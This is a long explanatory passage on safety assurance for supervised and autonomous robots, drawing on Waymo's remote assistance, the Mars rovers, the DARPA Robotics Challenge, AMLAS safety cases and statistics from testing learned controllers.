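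Suppose cars stop and ask agents 1,000 times whether a bus has active signals, the signals are active in 800 of those cases, and the agents give the wrong answer 2% of the time. They will wrongly answer "No" for 16 active buses and correctly answer "No" for 196 inactive ones. About one in 13 "No" answers would therefore send a car past an active bus, even though the agents are 98% accurate.

If a second agent with the same accuracy also had to answer "No", the figure would fall to about one in 600. As with two operators in one car, this holds only if their mistakes are independent, so the second agent needs different evidence, such as another camera, several seconds of video or a separate detector for extended stop arms. The second agent also needs the authority to keep the car stopped. If the two answers disagree, or either agent cannot tell, the car should keep waiting.

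A second check uses more staff time. If it doubled the help time in the earlier example from 30 seconds to a minute, the fan-out would fall from 41 robots to 21. A company might reserve it for questions where a wrong answer could kill someone. At the bin, one person could confirm that a tote is empty, but restarting the arm after someone has reached inside might need a second person or a sensor to independently confirm that the space is clear.

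### When no answer comes

A robot may get no answer because the connection has failed or because the human supervisor is busy, and each case needs its own fallback.

Engineers usually detect a lost connection with a timer. The remote station sends a short message at regular intervals, and the robot starts its fallback if none arrives within a set time. Suppose a teleoperated cart moves at 1 m/s, allows half a second without a message and then brakes evenly over 0.3 seconds. It travels 0.65 metres after the last message. A shorter timer would stop it sooner but cause more unnecessary stops on an unreliable network. The cart's own scanner must keep protecting people throughout, so its safety function must not depend on the connection.

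The driverless car companies describe similar fallbacks. Waymo says a car without a stable connection keeps driving until it finds a safe place to pull over, and Aurora's trucks are meant to pull off the freeway. A Motional car comes to a controlled stop, and the company may send someone to the scene if remote staff cannot resolve the problem. Markey's office points out that these plans depend on the vehicle being able to reach a safe place without help, even though it may have contacted remote staff because it could not determine where to go.

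During the San Francisco power cut, the main problem was that remote agents were slow to answer. By Waymo's account, the cars waited until an agent dealt with their requests. A timer that checks only the connection would not detect this delay, because the connection can work perfectly while a request sits in a queue. The robot needs a second timer for the answer itself, and somewhere to go when that timer runs out.

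Stopping can also be dangerous if a robot stops in the wrong place. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on behalf of the city's emergency services, reports that a disabled Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another car blocked a fire engine on its way to an active fire, and firefighters at the burning substation had to move a third so that other crews could get through.

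The city's dispatchers also had to wait when they called Waymo's hotline for emergency services. They made 31 calls totaling two hours and 36 minutes, including one that lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The largest number of reported incidents came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service, which ended new rides but did not clear the cars already in the road. SFMTA cautions that its records do not give a full picture and that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

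A safety case for a remotely supervised robot therefore has to specify where the robot may stop, for how long, and who will move it if the supervisor does not respond, because stopping is not always safe. An arm behind a fence can stay stopped all night if its gripper holds the load, but a delivery robot that stops in a fire exit blocks people's way out.

Another approach is to prevent the queue from forming. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available, brings in more staff or transfers work to another centre. This ties the size of the active fleet to the number of staff who can help it, but it works only if the company acts before requests surge. In San Francisco, nearly an hour passed between the rise in requests and the suspension of service.

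SFMTA wants California's regulators to require each company to have an emergency plan that matches the size of its fleet and to test it with public agencies in tabletop exercises and, where requested, on the road. These exercises could measure how long the last car waits when hundreds request help at once, a figure none of the seven companies gave Markey.

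## Where scripted routines fail in unpredictable surroundings

Waymo's rule for dark traffic signals led to blocked roads even though the code had no fault. The engineers had written a sensible rule for conditions that later changed. This is one of four ways a script can fail in unpredictable surroundings, and all four could happen at the bin.

Scripted routines sometimes fail because the programmers did not anticipate a situation. For example, a loose strap on one carton hooks around the next, and the arm lifts both. The vacuum pressure is good, so the program moves on to the transfer step with the second carton swinging underneath. A scripted arm stops in an unexpected situation only if a rule detects that something is wrong. Otherwise, the program follows whichever rule matches its sensor readings.

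A sensor reading can also trigger the wrong rule. The engineers may have written a rule for a person's arm in the bin, but if the gripper's contact sensor gives the same signal for a forearm as for a carton, the program follows the rule for cartons and switches on the suction.

Scripted rules can conflict. One rule might speed up the arm when the vacuum weakens, so that the carton reaches the belt before it falls, while another might slow the arm because a packer is leaning in.

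A rule that was correct when written can fail when an assumption behind it stops being true. For example, a program written to release cartons at the height of one conveyor will release them too high if the owner installs a lower one.

| Failure | How engineers can look for it beforehand | What helps during operation |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted situation | Trials with real goods, incident reports | Stopping when any reading is unusual |
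| Reading matches the wrong rule | Tests with objects chosen to mislead the sensor | A second sensor of a different kind |
| Conflicting rules | Model checking | A fixed order of priority |
| False assumption | A review after every change to the site | Measuring the assumed condition |

Engineers can find conflicting rules by examining the program alone. A readable program is not enough to find the other three, because engineers also need to know about cartons, sensors and people.

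### Why nobody can list every case

Suppose the team describes each pick by ten features, such as the carton's size, weight, surface and angle, the lighting, and where the packer is standing. If each feature has five values, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. At one minute per trial, testing them all would take more than 18 years of continuous work, and an eleventh feature would raise that to about 93 years.

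The verification tool at CERN could cover far more combinations than this in 41 seconds because a program's code determines exactly how it responds to each input. There is no comparable description of how a torn carton behaves in a suction gripper, so someone has to test it or rely on a simulation that may be wrong.

Testers do not need to try every combination, however, because most faults presumably depend on only a few features at a time. Ten features with five values each give 1,125 possible pairs of values, and each trial covers 45 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen trials can include every pair. Covering every group of three values takes at least 125 trials. Testing only pairs or groups of three is practical, but it gives no assurance about a hazard that needs four or five conditions together, as the hooked strap might.

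Adding conditions to a script does not help if they leave out the feature that matters. NASA's Mars rover Spirit made no forward progress on a 16-degree slope, but a few metres further on it climbed a 19-degree slope with only 20% slip. According to Biesiadecki, Leger and Maimone (2007), in *Tradeoffs Between Directed and Autonomous Driving on the Mars Exploration Rovers*, the surface looked the same in both places. A rule based on slope and appearance could not have predicted which slope the rover would be able to climb.

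McDermid and colleagues conclude that for robots in complex surroundings, engineers can realistically identify hazards only scenario by scenario, which leaves open whether they have considered enough scenarios. Abeywickrama and colleagues report that participants at the British regulators' workshop wanted safety cases to include explicit assumptions about the surroundings. Stating these assumptions lets a reviewer who knows the site notice what is missing, though it does not make the list of scenarios complete.

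### How rare situations add up

Situations that are each very rare can account for much of the total risk if there are enough of them. Suppose a robot faces ten common hazards, each arising once per 1,000 hours, and 10,000 rare ones, each arising once per million hours. Each group then produces one dangerous event per 100 hours.

The team tests the robot for 100,000 hours, or more than 11 years, and removes every hazard that appears. Each common hazard appears about 100 times, so the team finds and removes all ten. Each rare hazard has only a 9.5% chance of appearing (1 − e^−0.1), so about 9,050 of the 10,000 remain, and together they cause a dangerous event every 110 hours on average. Even a million hours of testing would leave about 3,700 rare hazards.

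A team can use its test record to estimate the chance that the next event will be of a new kind. The Good–Turing estimate of this chance is the share of recorded events that were the only one of their kind. In the example, about 905 of the 2,000 events would be one of a kind, so the chance is about 45%. A team whose incident log consists mostly of one-off events should therefore expect more new kinds. The estimate holds only while conditions stay the same, and it gives a dropped carton and a crushed hand equal weight unless the team analyses them separately.

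ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, deals with hazards that arise even though every part works as designed. McDermid and colleagues say it is concerned with showing that a system's nominal behaviour is safe. The standard sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. For known hazardous scenarios, engineers improve the function or restrict its use. They search for unknown ones through testing and experience on the road, then deal with those they find in the same way. The manufacturer then has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low, since nobody could prove that no unknown hazard is left.

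Performance levels do not cover this kind of risk, because no part fails when the arm lifts two cartons joined by a strap.

### A Mars rover in the sand

On 26 April 2005, the Mars rover Opportunity drove into a ripple of soft sand and dug its wheels in more than 10 centimetres deep. Getting it out took more than five weeks of planning, testing and careful driving, according to its operator, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (*Looking Back at 'Purgatory Dune'*, 2005).

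A radio signal takes between 8 and 42 minutes to travel to Mars and back, so nobody can steer a rover live. Drivers on Earth usually sent one sequence of commands a day. They could choose a directed drive, also called a blind drive, in which the rover follows a set path without looking ahead. Opportunity was on a blind drive when it got stuck. Drivers could also have the rover check its actual movement by comparing camera images, or let it look for obstacles and choose its own path.

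Biesiadecki and colleagues give a top speed of 124 metres an hour for blind drives, compared with 10 when the rover checked its movement with images and 6 when it also looked for obstacles. Power and temperature usually limited driving to 1.5 to 2 hours a day, so a rover that checked its movement throughout would have covered at most about 20 metres in that time.

The drivers also had good reason to think the ground was safe. The plain had almost no rocks, and Opportunity had already crossed many ripples without danger. Steve Squyres, who led the mission's science team, told Space.com in *A Mars Rover's Great Escape* that the team used blind drives only where it considered the terrain very benign. That assumption proved wrong at one ripple. On a blind drive, the rover estimates its position by counting wheel turns, so it counts turns as forward movement even when the wheels are spinning in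 place.

More onboard autonomy of the kind Opportunity had would probably not have prevented this. Opportunity's navigation software fitted flat discs, 2.6 metres across, to the terrain in its camera images and checked each one for steps, steep tilts and roughness. It then scored dozens of possible paths and chose one of the best. Engineers had written all of these rules, which concerned only the shape of the ground, so smooth, gently sloping soft sand would have passed.

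The same rules worked well in unfamiliar places when the engineers had anticipated the type of hazard. Spirit once drove over a ridge into terrain that no person had seen, and later images showed that it had steered around large rocks. By May 2005, the two rovers had driven more than 2.7 kilometres with this software. Engineered rules can therefore handle new places, but a script that fixes the path in advance has less room to adapt.

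A check for slipping would have helped Opportunity. Spirit had one when it entered a mix of sand and rocks like the one where a rock had jammed in its wheel more than 100 Martian days earlier. It stopped after detecting more than 90% slip, when two rocks were close to causing another jam. An early limit of 40% had proved too sensitive. The Planetary Society's *Mars Exploration Rovers Update* reports that Opportunity partly buried its wheels again in May 2006, but this time it ended the drive itself once it was no longer advancing. The check did not identify the soft ground in advance, but it limited how deep the rover dug.

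Biesiadecki and colleagues see quick adaptation as a strength of human planning. The drivers recognised the danger after just one wheel jammed, and could change their command sequences within a day to a week, while changing the rover's software took months to a year. The researchers still recommended that future rovers learn what slippery ground looks like, because no one had found a way to write it down as a rule.

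### Supervised robots at the DARPA Robotics Challenge

The rover's drivers had hours to plan each move, but operators at the finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge in June 2015 had one hour for eight tasks. DARPA, the US military's research agency, built a mock disaster site where robots had to drive a car, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, cross rubble and climb stairs. The eighth task was a surprise. The operators worked at a distance over a deliberately poor connection.

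For *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues collected voluntary reports from the teams and studied the videos. Because the reports were voluntary and the researchers had competed in the challenge, the study is not an independent accident investigation. They found that no robot was fully autonomous or fully under direct human control. Typically, a person marked an object, such as the valve, in a camera image, and the robot then carried out a plan written for that task. Most teams had only one plan per task.

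Small differences disrupted these plans. The South Korean team KAIST had trouble because the drill bit was slightly longer than the one it had practised with. The robot of the Japanese team AIST-NEDO misjudged the ground level by 4 centimetres and fell as it left the rubble. Routines that had worked reliably in the laboratory became erratic on a supposedly identical course.

Other situations were new to the teams. CHIMP, a robot from Carnegie Mellon University, fell sideways against a door frame. IEEE Spectrum reported that its team had hardly thought about this possibility, let alone prepared for it. *NimbRo Rescue* (2018) describes how a German team's robot became tangled in debris. The operators had never practised this and took so long to free the robot that its motors overheated.

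Supervision was meant to cover such gaps, but it also caused failures. Each of the six best teams made at least one major operator error that led to a fall, a failed task, a long delay or a reset, in which people had to go in and help the robot. In NimbRo's second run, an operator triggered the wrong motion, and the interface had no protection against dangerous commands. Time pressure caused problems by making operators hurry, but Atkeson and colleagues found no sign that robots fell because they moved too fast.

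The same problem recurred in DARPA's later underground robot contest, where one person supervised several machines. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) reports that operator errors made up a significant share of the winning team's mistakes in the first two events. The team blamed pressure, too little practice and the need to use several computers. Before the final, it moved all the controls onto one computer.

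Software bugs also caused falls or poor performance for three leading teams, despite long testing in simulation and on replica courses. Atkeson and colleagues doubt that formal verification would have helped much, because a proof needs simplifying assumptions and the real problems often come from what those assumptions leave out. They list more than a dozen ways their own robot models had been wrong, including friction that changed with leaking oil, dust and temperature. This objection is stronger for a legged robot, whose balance depends on such details, than for a gate interlock, where the important conditions are few and a switch can detect them.

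### The team that froze its robot

One team, WPI-CMU, attempted every task on both days without a fall or a reset and scored 14 of 16 points. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues (2015), in *No Falls, No Resets*, describe how its robot watched for signs that it was about to push itself over. It estimated a point on the ground:

p = x + v√(z/g) + Δ

Here x is the position of the robot's centre of mass above the ground, v is its horizontal speed, z is its height, g is gravitational acceleration, and Δ allows for outside forces and errors in the robot model. When p left a safe region between the feet while the robot was using its arms, the robot stopped its arms, kept its balance and waited for the operator.

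In an illustrative case, a 150-kilogram robot has its centre of mass one metre up, over the middle of its feet. It leans back at 0.1 metres per second while a wall pushes it with 60 newtons. The speed term adds 3.2 centimetres and the force about 4.1, so p is 7.3 centimetres behind the middle. If the safe region ends at 7 centimetres, the robot freezes, although its centre of mass has barely moved.

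Something similar happened in the team's second run, when the robot's forearm failed at the start of the cutting task, wedged the drill into the wall and pushed the robot backwards. The robot froze, and the operator brought it back to a stable position. On the rubble, the operators, rather than the robot, noticed that one foot had landed across two blocks. They stopped the robot and worked out how to step off.

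The robot walked slowly so that it could pause at any point. It took one 40-centimetre step every four seconds, a quarter of the speed its controller could manage reliably, and finished its first run with about 30 seconds to spare. A robot that needs momentum to stay upright cannot stop in mid-stride, so this safeguard does not suit every machine.

One team's success over two days is limited evidence, but it supports dividing the work between robot and person as this team did. The robot detected the sudden danger and stopped by itself, which gave a person time to solve a problem that no one had scripted. The arrangement still depended on the connection. On the second day, the team lost contact with its robot for at least six minutes in front of the stairs, and the robot stood still. Atkeson and colleagues wrote afterwards that they could easily have programmed it to continue alone.

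### Comparing methods on the same task

The challenge cannot show whether learned controllers would have done better, because the teams differed in their robots, operators and strategies as well as their software. A fair comparison would change only the control method.

*A human-in-the-loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (2026) compares the causes of failure at three levels of human involvement, using a two-armed robot on a mock building façade in a laboratory. When people controlled the robot directly, most failures came from poor alignment by the operator or from positions the arms could not reach. In automatic mode, the main causes were errors in perceiving or locating objects, choosing the wrong target, parts jamming on contact and limits on the arms' movement. The semi-automatic mode had perception errors, jamming and some operator misalignment. Adding automation therefore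 changed the causes of failure. The automatic mode relied on predefined targets and fixed steps, so the study compares amounts of supervision and does not test scripts against learning.

Walking over rough ground would be a good test of how scripted routines handle unpredictable surroundings, since falls are easy to count. *Deploying the NASA Valkyrie Humanoid for IED Response* (2019) reports 33 timed runs by Valkyrie, a supervised humanoid with an engineered controller, in trials for dealing with improvised bombs. The robot completed 19 runs, fell in 10 and got into a walking position it could not recover from in the other 4. In four of the falls, it caught its toe on a cinder block. Each foot followed a swing path fixed in advance, and the robot's estimate of its own position had drifted, so a path that should have cleared the block did not.

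Supervision was also slow. Even in the best runs, operators paused for half the time to wait for plans, confirm them or change the camera view.

A learned controller might have lifted the foot higher after the first contact, but the Valkyrie trials did not include one. Ten falls in 33 runs is a rate of 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 17% to 47%. Even if a learned controller had fallen only five times in 33 runs on the same blocks, chance could easily explain the difference. The system also presumably changed between runs, since they were used partly to find missing capabilities.

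Humanoids have become much faster since then. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) comes from IHMC, the institute whose team took second place in 2015. Its newer robot goes through doors and sorts objects automatically in tens of seconds, with little attention from the operator. These times show that the operator no longer slows the robot down, but they don't measure how often it falls.

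### Changing the surroundings instead of the robot

The main reply to all these failures is that engineers can make the surroundings more predictable. The Docklands Light Railway uses barriers to limit what its trains encounter, and a warehouse can do the same for its robots with a fenced floor, fixed lighting and standard containers.

If the warehouse keeps five of the ten features constant, the number of combinations falls from almost ten million to 5⁵ = 3,125. At one minute each, a team could test all of them in 52 hours.

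Even at the DARPA challenge, teams modified the robot's surroundings where they could. WPI-CMU put wooden blocks on the car seat so that the robot always sat in the same position, extended the accelerator pedal, and added a step and a wooden bar for the robot to hold. The robot got out of the car in all four attempts at the event, including the rehearsal, a task many other teams found very hard. WPI-CMU's success was also partly due to its strategy of having the robot lean on the car as much as possible.

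Fences, fixed lighting and standard containers make the surroundings more predictable, but they require money, take up floor space and remove some of the reasons for using a robot. A packer cannot work beside a fenced-off arm, and goods that do not fit the standard containers are excluded. The script also relies on these features staying the same, so the owner has to replace failed lamps, repair the fence and refuse deliveries in different boxes. The fence gives the least protection to people who go inside it for maintenance.

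The group that discussed railway inspection robots at the regulators' workshop noted that a robot must allow for trespassers, whom human-operated systems can often manage better. McDermid and colleagues add that it is unrealistic to assume that an autonomous system will always stay within its intended operating domain. The safety case has to cover what the robot does outside that domain, especially where handing control to a person is not feasible.

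In other places, the surroundings cannot be kept constant. In a home, furniture moves, children leave toys on the stairs and visitors bring dogs. A family could confine a robot to an empty room, but it would then be of little use. People send robots to disaster sites because the surroundings no longer match what anyone planned. DARPA told the teams in its 2015 contest a great deal about the course beforehand, but Atkeson and colleagues judged that none of the robots there could have coped with the damaged Fukushima nuclear plant.

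Tasks in which only part of the surroundings varies fall between these extremes. At the bin, the goods change every few seconds while the bin, the belt and the fence stay in place. Combining scripts with learning looks most attractive for tasks like these.

### Goldberg's case for combining engineering with learning

In the *Science Robotics* editorial *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, Ken Goldberg (2025), a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, calculates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the data used to train today's large language and image models. The largest dataset collected by people steering robots by hand amounted to about one year. At that rate, he writes, a general-purpose robot trained on as much data would arrive in 100,000 years.

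He considers two other sources of data. Simulation works well for robots that fly or walk, but is unreliable for handling objects, because an error of less than a millimetre can make a gripper drop a glass. If he is right, even a clear win for learned walking on cinder blocks would be weak evidence about picking cartons. Internet videos show people handling things, but nobody can yet extract their movements precisely enough.

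Goldberg therefore proposes putting robots to useful work now and recording what they do. Conventional engineering would make them reliable enough for customers to buy. It divides a problem into modules that engineers can test, repair and replace separately, and many of its methods rest on geometry and physics that people fully understand. Learned components would handle what is hard to model. His examples are Waymo and Ambi Robotics, whose machines have sorted more than 100 million packages and collected 22 years of robot data in four years. Goldberg co-founded Ambi, so he has a commercial interest in this approach.

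A working fleet is also a good way to find rare situations. Something that happens once in ten million packages would have occurred about ten times in Ambi's record, while few laboratories would be likely to see it even once. The company still has to notice it, because a data set of motor positions and video does not automatically include a note that someone nearly got hurt.

Other roboticists expect data to play the larger part. Goldberg moderated a debate for the same journal on whether the future of robotics lies in code or in data, and MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* reports that Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake argued for data-driven approaches. Goldberg cites the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who argued in 2019 that methods relying on data have overtaken careful human analysis across artificial intelligence, and he accepts that this will eventually happen in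 robotics too. The Robot Report presents the dispute as a choice between more data and traditional engineering, but Goldberg considers it an open question when data-driven methods will overtake engineering in robotics and what to build until they do.

His 100,000-year figure is open to challenge because it assumes that people will keep collecting data at the present rate. If the total doubled every year, starting from one year's worth, it would pass 100,000 years' worth after 17 years. Nobody knows whether a robot needs as much data as a language model. It might need far less for a narrow job such as sorting parcels, or far more to act safely around people.

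Engineers can test each module in a modular design separately, but most of the faults in the ROS study arose between components. A scripted module can also work as designed and still do the wrong thing because of wrong input from a learned module. For example, if the vision model labels a forearm as a carton, the verified picking routine will pick it up.

Goldberg's argument is mainly about how soon robots will become useful, but a more useful robot can still endanger people. He writes that Ambi's machines are fully autonomous but drop a package a few times an hour, and that human operators then help. If "a few" means three, a machine that runs 2,000 hours a year needs help 6,000 times. Whenever an operator has to reach into the machine to help, their safety depends on the gate, the lock and the protective stop.

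## What evidence can support a learned controller

The safety argument cannot rest on a gate when people share space with an arm run by a learned controller, or when a learned component provides the protection, as on the South Korean motor line. The team then has to show that the network itself behaves acceptably, which nobody can do by reading its code.

### Why reading the code is not enough

A neural network's code is short. It multiplies the sensor readings by stored numbers called parameters, adds the results, passes them through simple functions and repeats this many times. The same code could recognise cartons or tumours, depending on the parameters, which training software adjusts until the network's outputs match a set of examples closely enough.

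*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers replace a detailed written specification with data sets meant to represent the task. At the bin, the team supplies labelled pictures of forearms instead of a written description. If all the pictures show bare skin, the specification omits sleeves, and a reviewer would have to look through the pictures to notice.

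A frozen network can be as repeatable as a script, with some exceptions, so repeatability is not the property that learned controllers lack. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the TRI LBM Team (2025) at Toyota Research Institute tested controllers that start each calculation from random noise, so identical images can lead to different movements. The team notes that its simulator repeats a run exactly from the same random seed, but that controllers running on graphics processors are not guaranteed to do so. Engineers can largely remove these variations if they need to.

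It is harder to infer from tests how a learned controller will respond to untested inputs. If a script requires the vacuum to exceed a certain level, the condition covers every reading above that level, and a reviewer can see where the boundary lies. Nobody can read a network's boundaries from its parameters, so a correct response to one picture of a forearm is weaker evidence about a slightly different picture. Manganaris and colleagues list poor performance outside the training conditions among the well-known weaknesses of learned robot controllers, along with vulnerability to inputs deliberately altered to cause a mistake.

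### Building a safety case for a learned component

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building a safety case for a learned component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues first set it out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). It has six stages, and the team may have to return to an earlier stage if a problem arises in a later one.

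| Stage | What the team does | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Works out which of the system's safety requirements fall on the component | Descriptions of the system and its surroundings, and the component's requirements |
| Requirements | Turns these into measurable targets for the network | The targets, with expert reviews or simulations that support them |
| Data | Specifies, collects and checks the examples | Separate data sets, a log of how the team made them, and results of the checks |
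| Training | Trains candidate networks and chooses one | A log of design decisions and internal test results |
| Verification | Tests the network on data its developers have not used | Test results, any formal proofs, and a justification of the test data |
| Deployment | Installs the network and plans how to monitor it | A log of assumptions, a check of the hardware and results of integration tests |

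Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with a camera system that detects stop signs for a driverless car. In the scoping stage, the team derives a requirement for single video frames from the number of missed signs it could accept per 1,000 miles. The network must detect a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames, and report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1%. It must also place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

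A network could meet the 95% target for individual frames and still miss one sign in 20 completely, because a branch that hides the sign in one frame usually hides it in the next. If the network missed frames independently, it would miss three in a row only once in 8,000 times.

In the requirements stage, the team combines the three requirements for finding, classifying and locating objects into one score and sets a minimum of 0.90. The team has to justify that threshold because an average can hide a poor result on one requirement. The system must also maintain its score as conditions vary. The example has four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of daylight, obstruction and damage to the sign, which makes 1,728 combinations.

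At the data stage, the team checks whether the data are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. In the example, the pictures come from Germany, so the team has to remove signs that British roads do not have. There are too few pictures of heavy rain, so the team adds artificial ones. These increase the number, but their value as evidence depends on how closely artificial rain resembles real rain on a lens.

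Several candidate networks may meet the targets in training, and the team picks one that balances missed signs against false detections. People outside the development team hold back a separate set of pictures for verification, because developers who see the test pictures can end up fitting the network to them. This set has a deliberately high share of hard cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light.

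The team may have to compress the network, making its parameters less precise, to run it on a car's computer, so they repeat the tests on that hardware. They then continue to monitor the network during use. When developers applied AMLAS to software that helps diagnose prostate cancer, clinical use revealed a hazard missing from the original analysis, in which the software correctly detected cancer but marked too little of the tissue.

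*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to emergency braking for pedestrians, counts 34 pieces of evidence in the full AMLAS process. An assessor can check each one, which is better than relying on a claim that the network "works well". Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that some central questions remain open, including how to define precise safety targets for a network and how to justify that the data are good enough for safety. AMLAS focuses on perception and prediction networks that are trained on labelled examples before they go into use. It therefore suits a forearm detector better than a controller that learned its movements by trial and error.

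UL 4600, an American standard, applies the safety-case approach to a whole autonomous product, such as a driverless car. The developer has to argue that the product is acceptably safe, address a long list of topics that includes machine learning, and keep measuring whether the argument's assumptions hold once the product is in use. The standard does not prescribe a test with a pass mark. A safety case built with AMLAS could supply the part of the argument about a learned component.

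### How much a clean test record proves

Testing carries much of the weight in both approaches, and a simple calculation shows how far it can go. Suppose each trial has the same chance p of failure and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

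Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a team that sees no failures in 300 trials can claim with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 1%. The same rule applies to hours of operation. To support a claim of less than one dangerous failure per million hours, the team needs three million hours without a dangerous failure, or about 342 years of one robot running day and night. A hundred robots could do it in about 3.4 years. If one failure occurs, the total rises to about 4.7 million hours.

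Engineers make claims of this size for a protective stop without such a test because they can calculate its failure rate from data on its switches and contactors. A neural network has no comparable parts with known failure rates.

The calculation also depends on assumptions that often fail. If the team tests 30 cartons ten times each and the result depends mostly on the carton, the 300 trials provide little more evidence than 30 trials would, and the bound is closer to 10% than 1%. The trials must also resemble real use, and someone has to notice every failure. On the motor line, the software recorded two badly seated cables as successes.

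Software updates are the biggest problem for this evidence. The TRI LBM Team notes that its statistics describe particular trained networks and don't account for the randomness of training, so a second network trained on the same data could behave differently. If a company retrains its network every month, a hundred robots collect about 73,000 hours between updates. Even with no failures, that is only enough to support a claim of less than one failure per 24,000 hours. The company can argue that earlier hours still count because the change was small, but this is easier to show for a script, where a reviewer can see which lines changed, than for a network, where retraining may alter every parameter.

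Scripted robots do not escape this arithmetic, because claims about how their grippers handle torn cartons also have to rest on trials.

### What tests of learned robot arms measure

The Toyota study is among the most careful published tests of learned robot arms. The team trained its controllers on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations and tested them in 1,800 real runs and more than 47,000 simulated ones. In the real runs, two arms at a table attempted eight tasks, from turning a mug upright to coring and slicing an apple. Each controller had 50 attempts at each of these tasks under each set of conditions. The evaluators did not know which controller they were watching, and they used an image overlay to return the objects to the same starting positions.

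Even 50 successes in a row would not rule out a failure rate of about 6%, by the rule of three. The team made the tasks hard, aiming for success about half the time, because that makes differences between controllers easier to see. It was not trying to show that its robots rarely fail.

The study compared controllers trained on one task with controllers trained first on hundreds of tasks and then on that one. It also tested them under distribution shift, meaning conditions that differed from training. The team changed the lighting, camera positions, colours and textures in simulation. With the real robots, it used unfamiliar objects, added clutter or moved the task to another robot station.

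Success rates fell on most tasks when conditions changed, so a rate measured under normal conditions is likely to be too optimistic for a site that differs from the laboratory. On 16 familiar simulated tasks, the broadly trained controllers did clearly better than the single-task ones on 3 under normal conditions and on 10 under shifted conditions. This is good evidence that varied training data make a controller more robust.

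Some failures were hard to predict. When asked to turn a cup upside down, one broadly trained controller succeeded in only 33.5% of 200 simulated runs, and in 89 of them the robot never left its starting position. The team did not see this freezing under the shifted conditions, which were meant to be harder. An engineer cannot assume that a controller gets steadily worse as conditions move away from training.

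After the evaluation, the team found that a bug had scaled some of the training data incorrectly. In a smaller simulated comparison, correcting the bug made little difference under normal conditions but improved performance under distribution shift. Such a bug isn't visible in the finished network, so a safety case also needs evidence about the training code.

Errors in human scoring also limit what a test can show. Reviewers rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real runs and disagreed with the original judgment of success in 2.31% of them. A test with that much scoring error cannot establish a failure rate below 1%, however many runs it includes.

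Work from 2026 confirms that most real-world tests are small. *X2Real* (2026) notes that reliable evaluation needs repeated trials across tasks and starting conditions, but the number of available robots limits how many trials researchers can run. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), a low-cost benchmark, covers seven learned models in just over 800 real runs of 90 seconds each, or about 20 hours in total, compared with the three million hours in the earlier calculation.

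One of the seven models, ACT, was given five attempts at each task. It succeeded in 9 of 50 attempts (18%) on ten tasks under familiar conditions and 3 of 40 (8%) on eight tasks under changed ones. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the two sets of tasks were not the same. The low rates show that this model was far from dependable, but they don't indicate how well the best available models perform.

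*Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports that controllers meant for many tasks are usually more sensitive to the camera's viewpoint and the starting positions of the robot and objects than to lighting or background texture. At the bin, a camera knocked out of place may therefore cause more trouble than a failed lamp. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) argues that a single score for a long household task hides the step at which changed conditions reduce performance, and it compares matching runs step by step.

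A controller can also score well for the wrong reason. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) warns that a controller may rely on the layout of a test instead of the instruction. If the requested carton was always on the left during training and testing, a robot could score perfectly by always reaching left, and it would still reach left when a packer's hand was there.

### Why task success is not a safety measure

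The factor-based study notes that benchmarks for these controllers focus on generalisation and do not measure safety. The Toyota team measured the success rate and the share of steps completed, neither of which would record how close the apple knife came to a person.

Suppose one controller completes 990 of 1,000 picks, but in two of the ten failures it swings a carton across the packer's side of the bin. Another completes only 800 and stops safely in the other 200. The first is more dangerous despite its higher success rate. A successful pick can also be dangerous if the carton passes a few centimetres from someone's face on its way to the belt.

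A safety test would count events such as contacts above the force limit, movements into a forbidden area and late stops, then divide the counts by the hours people spent within the robot's reach. It would also include people acting as they normally do at the bin, or dummies in their place.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Driverless cars are the main systems with learned components that have a large public record of injuries. Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver on ordinary streets in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. At an assumed average of 15 mph, that is about 18 million hours, far more than any laboratory could collect.

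Waymo compares its crash count with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes. The intervals cover only chance variation in Waymo's own crashes and don't include uncertainty in the human figure.

| Outcome of the crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
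|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The reduction varies by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 12 crashes in which an airbag deployed, against an expected 241. For rear-end collisions, the figures were 34 and 57. These counts include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

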